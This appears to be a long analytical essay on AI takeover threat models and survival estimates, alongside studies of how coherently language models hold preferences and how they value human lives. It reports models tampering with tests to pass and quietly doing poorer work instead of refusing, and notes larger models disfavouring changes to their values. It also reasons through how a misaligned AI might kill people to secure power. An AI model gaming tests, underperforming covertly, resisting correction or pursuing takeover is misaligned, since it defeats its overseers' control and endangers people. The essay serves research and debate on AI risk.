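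This kind of humility would also protect people from conclusions the AI reaches by reflecting. A humble AI might come to believe that better-designed beings deserved Earth more than we do, and still not act on it, because humans disagreed. In a related argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith says we don't need to build AIs that pursue long-term outcomes extremely hard. He is least worried about AIs of intermediate capability, which he considers the most important for today's researchers to make safe.

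Both are proposals about what to build, so they offer little reassurance about an AI that has already taken over. Such an AI has shown that it will act without anyone's permission. Humility, like a concern for people, would also have to survive as an AI reconciled its conflicting values, and the AI might come to see deferring to less capable minds as a flaw.

Schwitzgebel also considers an AI inspired by Daoism, which would value the untamed patterns of the world and view humans much as a nature lover views wild animals. It would not interfere with life's sometimes painful course, even for people's supposed benefit. A commenter thought this was dangerous because an AI that admired humans as part of nature might start to preserve their natural beauty against their wishes, or manage them so discreetly that they thought they were running their own affairs. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

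## Language models: how coherent their preferences are and how they value people

The two-outcome claim assumes that an AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable. Theory doesn't settle whether this must happen, but researchers can give today's language models thousands of choices and check whether their answers are consistent. The same answers give some evidence of how the models value people.

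### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards one letter.

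They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are one unit apart and each variance is a half, the language model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. When its choices contradict each other, no set of means and variances predicts them well, so the quality of the fit is a measure of coherence.

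The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models were also more decisive, and their preferences were less often circular. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes were circular, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

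This is the most direct evidence that coherence grows with capability, but the accuracy of the fit depends only on which option a model chooses more often. A model that picks the habitat over the factory 55 per cent of the time counts the same as one that always picks it, so a good fit can hide a lot of variation between answers.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If training mostly produced arbitrary drives, models from different companies would probably disagree more, so the similarity gives some support to Carlsmith's view that human text makes an AI's motives less alien, at least in its stated preferences. But the models could also share mistakes.

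### What a life is worth to a model

To compare how models value different groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

They then calculated how many people in one group have the same utility to a model as one person in another. By this measure GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

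These ratios look more extreme than the underlying utilities. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). Saving ten times as many people adds only 2.3a to the utility, so a modest difference in how the model rates two groups produces a tenfold exchange rate.

One reader reran part of the experiment with the released code and suspected that the models had misunderstood the question. The original wording offered, for instance, 600 Christians saved from terminal illness or 500 Muslims saved. A model could take these as two pieces of news and say which it would rather hear, without assuming that the other group dies. The reader added the deaths to each option, and GPT-4o's exchange rates shrank:

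| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---:|---:|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

*Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities can differ. He added that the rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering, and he agreed that a model has no single utility function.

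Mazeika and colleagues had themselves checked for effects of wording by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the question and relabelling the options. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But a high correlation mainly shows that the ranking stays similar, and GPT-4o could keep ranking Japanese lives above American ones while the exchange rate between them fell from six to below two.

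The order of the options also affects the answers. Some models always pick "A", or always "B", when two outcomes are close. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a fifty-fifty split, and the utilities then fit the other choices better. Indifference is a reasonable explanation for close calls, but it is less convincing for a case the same reader reported, in which GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saving a life 68 per cent of the time in one order and almost never in the other. The first author couldn't reproduce the preference for $30. When the wording made the death explicit, the model nearly always saved the life.

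The finding about selfishness is doubtful too. In the reader's smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued years of healthy life for "you" far more than the same years for "you" described as an AI assistant, so it may not have taken "you" alone to mean an AI.

The logarithmic curve would matter more for human survival than the ratios between countries, if an AI ever acted on it. In the model with two aims, a concern with logarithmic returns on resources always received a share of them. Logarithmic returns on the number of people alive are less reassuring. Going from one survivor to four billion would give 97 per cent of the utility of going from one to eight billion, and going from one to eight million would give 70 per cent. An AI with this concern would try hard to prevent extinction, but might let half of humanity die for a modest gain elsewhere. There is no evidence that the curve holds for such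 large numbers.

Two other results bear on takeover. Larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although some capable models were exceptions. Larger models also discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, when choosing between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. A hyperbolic discounter is least patient about delays that start immediately, and keeping Earth habitable would require that kind of delay.

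### When an improved option loses

A utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. A harder test is to make one option slightly better and see whether the model still chooses it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, with the original in the middle. They kept 100 sets whose intended order another AI could reliably recover, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each.

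A coherent model should choose an improved version at least as often as the version it improves on. Ajayi and colleagues counted how often a model's choices followed this rule across all seven versions. Some models could also reason in writing before they answered:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
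| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not available |

Coherence in this sense doesn't steadily increase with size. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and even with reasoning it did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. But companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning helped five of the six models that could use it.

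When shown two versions of the same outcome side by side, the models usually chose the better one, and GPT-5.4 did so 99 per cent of the time. But it might also choose the worse version over some third statement, and that statement over the better version. Circular preferences like these leave an agent open to a money pump.

The test is strict, because a single changed answer out of twenty can break the rule. On average, 59.5 per cent of the series of seven passed. If reversals occurred independently at each of the six steps, about 8 per cent of steps would have one. Mazeika and colleagues found far fewer contradictions, but they mostly compared outcomes that had little to do with each other. Contradictions are easier to find among options that are nearly alike, so both results could be right.

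The test can also give a model too high a score. A model that makes the same choice whichever version it sees always passes, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. This may explain part of the high score for Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices hardly changed as the outcomes improved. With reasoning, only 58 per cent of its series showed a clear upward trend, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had the lowest score in the table.

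With reasoning, the models followed the rule 89 per cent of the time for outcomes about life and species, but only 39 per cent for outcomes about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from, which are sharper about freedom and religion than about life. If this pattern persisted in a superintelligence, its concern for people's lives might be fairly well defined, while its concern for their freedom could depend on how it happened to resolve the contradictions.

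*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) considers whether one model's repeated choices reflect a mix of several preference orderings. Such a model would resemble the AI whose drives ranked habitat, museum and factory differently. A single utility function might fit its average choices reasonably well, but we couldn't infer from that which ordering would prevail if the model made its values consistent.

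### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure something else under the name of incoherence. They ask whether capable AIs will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To find out, they give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. An AI that always turned Earth into a factory when asked to preserve the planet would have an error-incoherence of zero, because its mistake would never vary.

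Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer. But the pattern also appeared when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

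Model size had mixed effects on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as incoherent or more so, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so in effect they learned which point to aim for before they could reach it reliably.

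This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because the two measures can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, with 90 from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 10, with 2 from bias and 8 from variance. The larger model is far more accurate and its answers scatter less, but its error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance) is 80 per cent instead of 10, because it makes almost no consistent mistakes.

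The measures also treat randomness differently. Mazeika and colleagues combine repeated answers before they judge how well a ranking fits, which removes much of the scatter, whereas Hägele and colleagues count it. A model also needs only one letter to choose between two outcomes, while repairing software takes many steps in which errors can accumulate. A model could therefore rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still be unreliable at bringing about those it ranks highest. Coherence in the two-outcome claim refers to the ranking, while reliability has more to do with optimisation power.

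Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, takeover may be less likely. But their prediction is less relevant to what happens after a takeover, because an AI that couldn't carry out a long plan probably wouldn't have gained power.

A capable AI could also reduce its own randomness. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If the larger model in the example averaged 32 answers, its variance would fall from 8 to 0.25 and its error-incoherence from 80 to 11 per cent. As they point out, an AI usually can't take an action 32 times and average the results. But it could compare 32 plans before acting.

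They also chose tasks with clear correct answers, so what training rewarded closely matched what the developers wanted. They worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve. Rewarding an AI when people say they are pleased is one way of rewarding the wrong thing, so the results give little reassurance about proxies.

### Whether preferences and character carry over

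A model may do nothing to bring about an outcome it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. Each prompt included a promise that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges compared the entries without seeing the promise.

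Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse work:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the result |
|---|---:|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

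The models could clearly improve their work, but they didn't do so when offered an outcome they preferred. This counts against reading GPT-4o's exchange rates as evidence that it would sacrifice ten people to save one. The preferences could still be real, because many of the outcomes were saving the lives of people from different countries or religions, and a professional writer who preferred one charity to another might work equally hard for both.

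The harmful outcomes did affect the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Even after they removed outright refusals, the remaining entries were worse than those written with no cause attached. This suggests that a trained aversion to harm can carry over to tasks that only ask the model to write well. It gives some hope that trained kindness will generalise too, although developers would presumably prefer an AI that refused openly to one that quietly did poor work.

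There is less evidence about long tasks. Mazeika and colleagues inserted their preference questions at ten points in long records of software repair and found that the utilities barely changed. This shows that a lot of unrelated technical text doesn't disturb a model's stated preferences, but it doesn't show what a model would do after weeks of work on a task that kindness made harder.

A model's character also depends on its instructions. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as Bernie Sanders or as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities correlated at only 0.13. One participant in the online debate about AI kindness argued that a model trained only to predict text reproduces the whole range of human kindness in that text. They thought that training for helpfulness and harmlessness seems to make models kinder, but that training for other objectives could make them more inclined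 to seek power. If so, an AI's concern for people may depend heavily on the last stages of its training and on the role it has taken on.

Agents can also pursue aims that nobody gave them. For example, models asked to write software have sometimes tampered with the tests used to score their work instead of solving the problem.

### Changing what a model prefers

An AI with fixed values would protect them against change. Mazeika and colleagues looked for an early sign of this by asking models to rate futures in which their preferences had reversed. For example, a model that would much rather save a child than receive a kayak would have to rate a future in which it preferred the kayak. Larger models rated such futures lower, especially when the reversed preference was strong.

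Mazeika and colleagues note that this result doesn't mean current models actively resist changes to their values. It also has a simpler explanation. Anyone who cares about children would dislike a future in which a powerful AI cared more about kayaks, whether or not they wanted to protect the AI's present values. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask about changes that the model rates as improvements.

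For now, developers can alter a model's stated preferences by further training. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. Agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions held back from training. However, the 12,746 questions were built from only 373 outcomes, each appearing about 68 times, so most of the test questions were probably new pairings of outcomes the model had seen in training. The model's political bias also fell, which suggests the training had some wider effect.

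Retraining changed Llama's stated preferences, but it is unclear how much else it changed. Those preferences poorly predicted its answers to open questions, which matched its highest-utility option only 36.6 per cent of the time before retraining and 30.0 per cent afterwards.

### Stated choices and final aims

In the experiment on terminal illness, the models ranked saving lives above nearly all the sums of money on offer, according to *Utility Engineering*'s first author. Taken at face value, these rankings show more than a small concern for people. But a model can give the same answer, "save a child", because it wants the child to live, because a helpful assistant would say so, or because people usually answer that way in the text it learned from. Only the first reason would be a concern for humans that matters after a takeover, and even then the model might want the child to live just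 as a means to something else.

The experiments also can't detect concerns as small as the ones Christiano has in mind. With twenty answers to a question, the smallest preference that can show up is one answer in twenty. A satiable aim with a weight of a millionth could save humanity, but it would almost never change a model's choice between two unrelated outcomes. Whether a model appears to care about people therefore doesn't show whether it has such an aim.

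Current models also still have contradictory preferences, and they can't act on them at will or deliberately rewrite themselves. A superintelligence would have resolved at least some of these contradictions. One participant in the kindness debate pointed out that an AI's most important goal will probably survive this process, but that it is much less clear what a mind with many goals will end up wanting. None of these experiments followed a model through such a process, so they can't show whether its concern for people would survive it.

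## After an AI takeover: estimates of how many people would survive

Greenblatt gives the most detailed guess in his notes for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people alive to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. There is no experiment to settle the matter, so all his inputs are judgements, as are those of the people who disagree with him. But he gives a figure for each step, so readers can see which steps others dispute.

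### What counts as dying

Greenblatt counts an event as a takeover only if AIs seize effectively all power, which excludes gaining it through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. He defines death broadly, to include changing people without their informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as death or that effectively turns them into someone else. By this definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would have killed everyone, even if they were all still biologically alive.

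Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human in this universe dead, in this broad sense, within 300 years. It isn't extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to become something very unlike humans. If everyone dies and the AI later simulates new humans with no real connection to the people who died, those simulations don't count as survivors.

Greenblatt's figures cover only whether people survive, so a person whom the AI keeps in misery counts as alive. He notes that some fates could be as bad as death or worse.

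### Deaths from industry

AIs with all the power and no reason to spare people would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks it is about 85 per cent likely that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because they expect someone to reward them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that such a motive isn't enough. The chance that it exists and suffices is then

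0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70 per cent.

He lowers the chance that the motive isn't enough from 20 to about 15 per cent, because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motive, above one part in a thousand, which would overcome most of the obstacles. He also adjusts for the possibility that some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. On average, about 30 per cent of people die this way. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points, futures in which most people die for 7, and futures in which fewer die for another 7 or so.

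### How a small motive can fail

One obstacle is impatience. An AI that discounted the future by even 0.1 per cent a year would lose about 80 millionths of what it values from a month's delay, so the 20 per cent figure depends heavily on whether AIs discount the future at all.

Competition between AIs is another obstacle, because an AI that paused for people's sake would fall behind any rival that didn't. The number of AIs also matters, because any one of them that wants to industrialise Earth can do so unless the others stop it. If ten AIs shared power and each had an independent 85 per cent chance of wanting to spare people, the chance that all ten would want to is only about 20 per cent. AIs with similar training would probably have more similar goals than this assumes, and nine that cared about people might restrain the tenth or make a deal with it. Still, Greenblatt's 85 per cent estimate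 is easier to apply to a single ruling AI than to a group.

An AI might also, as mentioned earlier, just neglect such a trivial priority.

The commenter who compared galaxies with peaches thought that small motives fail by default. But Greenblatt counts only motives that the AI would devote resources to, so this is an objection to the 85 per cent. Someone who agrees with the objection may still accept the 20 per cent.

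### Killing to win, and killing on purpose

A small motive to spare humans offers much less protection while the AI is still fighting for power. An AI that values human survival at a millionth of everything it could own would kill everyone if this raised its chance of winning by two in a million. If it valued human survival at a thousandth, an increase of 0.2 percentage points would be enough. The AI would take a serious risk of losing to avoid killing people only if human survival were among its main priorities.

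If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. This includes deaths from earlier failed attempts and killings that help the AI keep power. He is very unsure, and thinks the toll could be a majority of people or almost nobody.

One LessWrong commenter thought AI was by far most likely to cause human extinction during a takeover. The commenter argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that once it had enough robots to do without people, it could remove all these threats with an engineered virus. The commenter could imagine a takeover without mass killing only if one AI became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, which Greenblatt considers unlikely.

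Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that killing many people early would provoke a stronger response and make the result less predictable. If an AI gained control gradually, killing might no longer help it by the end. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent. Others objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule or need foreigners to buy their minerals, while an AI would need neither. That difference removes one reason for restraint, but an AI that could still lose would have to worry about provoking people.

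Greenblatt also includes a small chance that an AI would want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI might acquire strange preferences about what humans should be like. Someone might also threaten to harm humans to influence a third party who cares about them. He estimates an 8 per cent chance of many deaths from these causes and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

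| Cause | People who die, on average | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---:|
| Industrial expansion | about 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | about 25%, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 5% |
| Active wishes to harm | not stated (8% chance of many deaths) | 4% |
| All causes, as Greenblatt combines them | about 50% | about 25% |

The totals roughly match the separate estimates. If the three chances of extinction are independent, humanity has a 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78 per cent, chance of avoiding all three, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of extinction. If an AI's active wish to harm people kills 6 per cent of them on average, the share who survive all three causes of death is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.94, or 49 per cent.

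### Selling people to aliens

An AI that didn't care about people might still expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or for the information needed to recreate them. Soares allows that an AI might sell scans of people's brains. Friendly buyers might recreate those people and give them a little space to live in.

He doesn't find this very comforting, because people would be relying on the competence and compassion of aliens. A buyer might alter people's minds before reviving them, or revive them in a zoo billions of years later. In his reply to Greenblatt's notes, he was also sceptical of what looked to him like odds above 50 per cent for such a specific outcome.

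Scans of people are easier to store than people are to house, so the prospect of a sale gives the AI a stronger reason to scan people than to let them live. Under Greenblatt's condition, scanned people have survived only if they would accept being scanned on reflection. Many might prefer it to simply dying, but still object if they knew what the buyer had planned.

### Payment from worlds where alignment worked

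Someone the AI will never meet might also reward it for sparing humans. In acausal trade, two parties that can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each can predict that the other will do its part only if it does the same. For example, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality keeps splitting into branches. Humans who had solved alignment in one branch could use some of their resources to further the aims of an AI that had taken over in another, if it was the kind of AI that spares its humans.

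Soares argued in 2022 that hopes of this kind mostly rest on confusion. An AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only if it ends up with more paperclips. Suppose people ask it for half the universe and promise to use their half to run many copies of it and reward those that shared. If it shares and gets back 1 per cent of the universe as a reward, it ends up with 51 per cent. It would do better to take everything, because the reward is only part of the half it gave up.

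He also thought an AI would know when it was in the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. Even if someone were simulating the AI, he saw no particular reason they would reward it for kindness to humans rather than for making corkscrews.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) accepts several of these points and proposes a different deal. Humans who succeed at alignment and go on to control a large part of the universe would simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. When an AI takes over in one of the simulations, the humans watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and change its own code so that it can never harm them. It must do this before it becomes much smarter or tries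 to find out whether it is in a simulation. The humans then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.

An AI that takes over in the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it gives to this. By sparing people it gains ten planets if it is being simulated and loses one if it isn't, so the deal is worth taking when

10q > 1 − q,

which means when q is above one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. The AI could go on to conquer the universe afterwards. As it expanded, it would become more and more confident that nobody was simulating it, but by then it would have made itself unable to harm people.

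This avoids the earlier plan's arithmetic problem because the AI's reward comes from worlds that humans control, and humans ask for one planet instead of half the universe. The simulators would also be far more advanced than present-day humans and would have superintelligences, so a young AI might well be unable to detect the simulation. Matolcsi expects an AI to regard its creators' descendants as some of its most likely simulators, and they would have a reason to reward mercy toward humans. He wrote the essay partly so that future AIs could read it and learn that some humans would want to make this deal.

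### What the deal would cost

A single planet understates what the AI would give up, since sparing Earth may also delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay costs at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, even if aliens are expanding towards us. Suppose humans succeed in a fraction p of comparable worlds and AIs take over in the rest. To compensate each of those AIs for losing a fraction c of its resources, the successful humans must pay a fraction

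x = c(1 − p) / p

of their own. For a year's delay:

| Worlds in which humans succeed | What they must pay |
|---|---:|
| 20 per cent | 4 × 10⁻⁸ of their resources |
| 1 per cent | a millionth |
| One in a million | 1 per cent |
| One in a billion | ten times what they have |

At the top of the table, very few people would have to agree to the deal. Matolcsi calculates that if humanity divided the universe equally among everyone now alive, 80 people could together provide a hundred-millionth of it, though they would have to offer more than that to make the deal attractive.

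Soares thinks we are more likely to be near the bottom of the table. A 20 per cent estimate of humanity's chance of solving alignment may reflect uncertainty about a fact that is much the same in every branch. Humanity might succeed in nearly all the branches that start from today, or in almost none. If success in a doomed world needed 75 independent quantum coin tosses to come up right, p would be less than one in 10²². Even if the survivors offered everything they had, they could hardly get a single star for the others in exchange.

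Matolcsi replied that this seems inconsistent with Soares's choice of career. Whether a particular researcher is born, or loses a month to illness, depends partly on quantum accidents. Greenblatt gave an example in which the risk of takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never existed. In that case, a single accident around the time of his conception would have changed the odds by that much, which is far more than one in 10²². Matolcsi argued that if no accident of this kind matters, the researcher's work doesn't matter either, and Soares should be buying malaria nets instead.

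Soares answered that he doesn't know which kind of world he lives in, and that his work is worth doing because of the worlds in which it matters. He agreed that 75 coin tosses could change a great deal over 50 years, because different people would be born. But the survivors in those branches would be more distant relatives, and they would have many other lost populations to consider. The example also doesn't show that success is common. If humans succeeded in only one branch in ten billion, they still couldn't offer enough to compensate for a year's delay.

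### Who would keep the promise

Even if successful humans could keep the pledge, they might prefer to use the resources for something else. Matolcsi would gladly give up ten planets today to stop an AI from killing everyone he knows, but he worries that after a million safe years he might no longer see the point. One commenter compared his pledge to a child's promise to spend all their adult wealth on comics and action figures. Matolcsi thought a child who had solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of that wealth would usually pay. If the AI sees only an even chance that humans will honour the pledge, they can make up for this by promising twice as much.

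Another commenter pointed out that AIs can run simulations as well. An AI that had won could simulate young AIs and reward those that ignored humans, and because it would control most of the universe, it could put more resources into this than the surviving humans could. On this view, simulations don't improve on ordinary bargaining, in which a side with a small chance of winning gets a correspondingly small share. Greenblatt readily accepted this, because a share of one hundred-millionth would be enough to keep people alive.

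Habryka argued similarly but less hopefully that trade between branches can only spread the benefits of success, so if humans almost never solve alignment, they have almost nothing to offer. Greenblatt disagreed because he expects other species to be more competent than we are, and some might rescue less fortunate civilisations as a kind of insurance. Soares doubted that they would have enough resources to do this, since whatever makes alignment hard for us probably makes it hard for others too.

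Soares and Matolcsi continued in private and began to draft terms for a bet. Soares conceded one technical point. He had argued that distant simulators couldn't tell which civilisations had really existed, so they would waste most of their effort on imaginary ones. He now agreed that the simulators could wait for real aliens nearby to build a misaligned AI, and that AIs might accept convincing simulated offers in any case.

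He still thought this amounted to selling people to local aliens. He also still thought a buyer was more likely to be acting on a whim than keeping an agreement, though he no longer considered buyers who keep agreements extremely rare. He expects the future people get from such a sale to be weird rather than nice. When people ask what they will experience after an intelligence explosion, his first answer is still oblivion.

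A few kinds of AI would refuse the deal whatever reward the humans offered. One might dismiss the idea that it is in a simulation. Another might want something so cruel that no decent simulator would give it ten planets to do it on. The deal also does little to prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every death, but an AI that could win the real universe by destroying a country would accept the deduction. The deal might still remove the AI's reason to hunt down the survivors.

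### Rival estimates

Christiano and Greenblatt are both often quoted as saying 50 per cent, but Christiano's figure is the chance that a takeover kills billions of people, while Greenblatt's is the average share of people who die. Christiano thinks trade and similar considerations matter more for survival than any concern the AI itself has for people. He could accept a 50 per cent chance that an AI cares slightly about people, but thinks 10 per cent is too low.

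A reader who commented under Greenblatt's notes agreed with much of the reasoning but gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI would have any motive to spare people. The reader put about 1 per cent on concern from training, 1 per cent on trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent on aliens. The reader argued that training would have to go very well to produce a concern for actual humans that a superintelligence couldn't satisfy with something else, and that a takeover would probably not have happened if training had gone that well. If alignment failed but the AI still had some aim about people, the reader thought crude simulated humans who constantly praised the AI would nearly always satisfy it. The reader also thought aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, and not feel that a trillion happy beings elsewhere made up for it.

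A takeover is evidence that alignment went badly, so we shouldn't estimate the AI's concern for people as if it were a randomly chosen, well-trained AI. Greenblatt answers that a slight respect for existing creatures is reasonably likely to appear even if developers do only what is commercially convenient. An AI could also care slightly about people and still take over because it cared more about something else.

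To see how much this disagreement matters, we can rerun the estimate in a simplified form. Suppose that everyone dies if the AI has no motive to spare them. If it has one, the motive proves too weak 15 per cent of the time, and industry then kills 70 per cent of people. Otherwise industry kills a tenth. The takeover kills a quarter of those who are left, and active wishes to harm kill 6 per cent of the rest. With Greenblatt's 85 per cent for the existence of a motive, this gives almost exactly his result. Changing one input at a time gives:

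| Input | People who die, on average | Chance of extinction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greenblatt's figures | 51% | 22% |
| 50% chance that a motive exists | 71% | 54% |
| 12.5% chance that a motive exists | 93% | 89% |
| 1% chance that a motive exists | 99% | 99% |
| A motive always suffices | 46% | 22% |
| A motive suffices half the time | 64% | 22% |
| The takeover kills half of those left | 68% | 22% or more |
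| The takeover kills 90% of those left | 94% | 22% or more |

The chance that the AI has any motive to keep people alive has by far the largest effect on the estimated risk of extinction. Greenblatt and the reader would disagree almost as much even if they agreed about impatience, industrial races and neglect. Most of their difference also comes from motives supplied by others, since the reader gives concern from training only a 1 per cent chance and Greenblatt doesn't say how his 85 per cent divides between the AI's own concern and outside rewards. Independent chances of 50 per cent for concern, 40 per cent for aliens and 50 per cent for acausal trade would produce his figure, as would many other combinations. If the same facts that make alignment hard also leave the AI without concern and its trading partners without resources, the chances aren't independent and the total should be lower.

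Yudkowsky and Soares don't break their view down this way. According to Matolcsi, they tell people there is a more than 90 per cent chance that AI will kill their children. If they changed nothing else in the simplified calculation, they would need to put the chance of a sufficient reason to care at the outset, whether from concern or reward, below about 18 per cent to get average deaths above 90 per cent. A chance that low fits what they write about distorted and missing values. They could also get average deaths above 90 per cent by expecting a much deadlier takeover.

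Another LessWrong writer, replying to Greenblatt, relies mainly on that second route and expects takeover to kill about 89 per cent of people on average. The writer thinks people would resist desperately once an AI's industry threatened to boil the oceans, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Societies also tend to withstand damage up to a point and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. Air crashes show a similar pattern. About half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Finally, the writer expects some AIs to be irrational and doubts they would carefully weigh human lives against lost galaxies.

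These are good reasons to expect extreme outcomes, but an average of 50 per cent could mean that nearly everyone dies in half of takeovers and almost nobody dies in the rest. The resistance argument also applies mainly before the AI has secured its power, because desperate people might be no threat to it afterwards.

The 89 per cent itself depends on how the writer sorts the outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
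|---|---:|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1 per cent | 63% |

If about half of people die in the middle group, an average of 89 per cent die across the first two groups. That is the average for all takeovers only if the last group contains no takeovers. If ten of the last group's 63 percentage points were takeovers with hardly any deaths, the average would fall to 70 per cent. Greenblatt's disagreement with this writer is therefore partly about how often an AI could take power without killing many people.

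### Whether "half" sounds too good

One participant in the debate with Christiano worried that his figure would make people too relaxed. People might hear that a takeover means a 50 per cent chance of death and a 50 per cent chance of a long and happy life under a slightly kind AI, and some might prefer that gamble to halting AI development and dying of old age. The participant thought "misaligned AI kills everyone" could be a reasonable simplification for many audiences because it causes about the right amount of concern, but later regretted how they had put this point.

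Christiano objected that the simplified message is wrong. He guessed that losing control of the future with a 50 per cent chance of dying is about 70 per cent as alarming as losing it with a 90 per cent chance. He said that other things, such as whether people believe a takeover could happen, make much more difference in practice. The participant found this puzzling, because a 95 per cent risk seemed nearly twice as bad as a 50 per cent risk.

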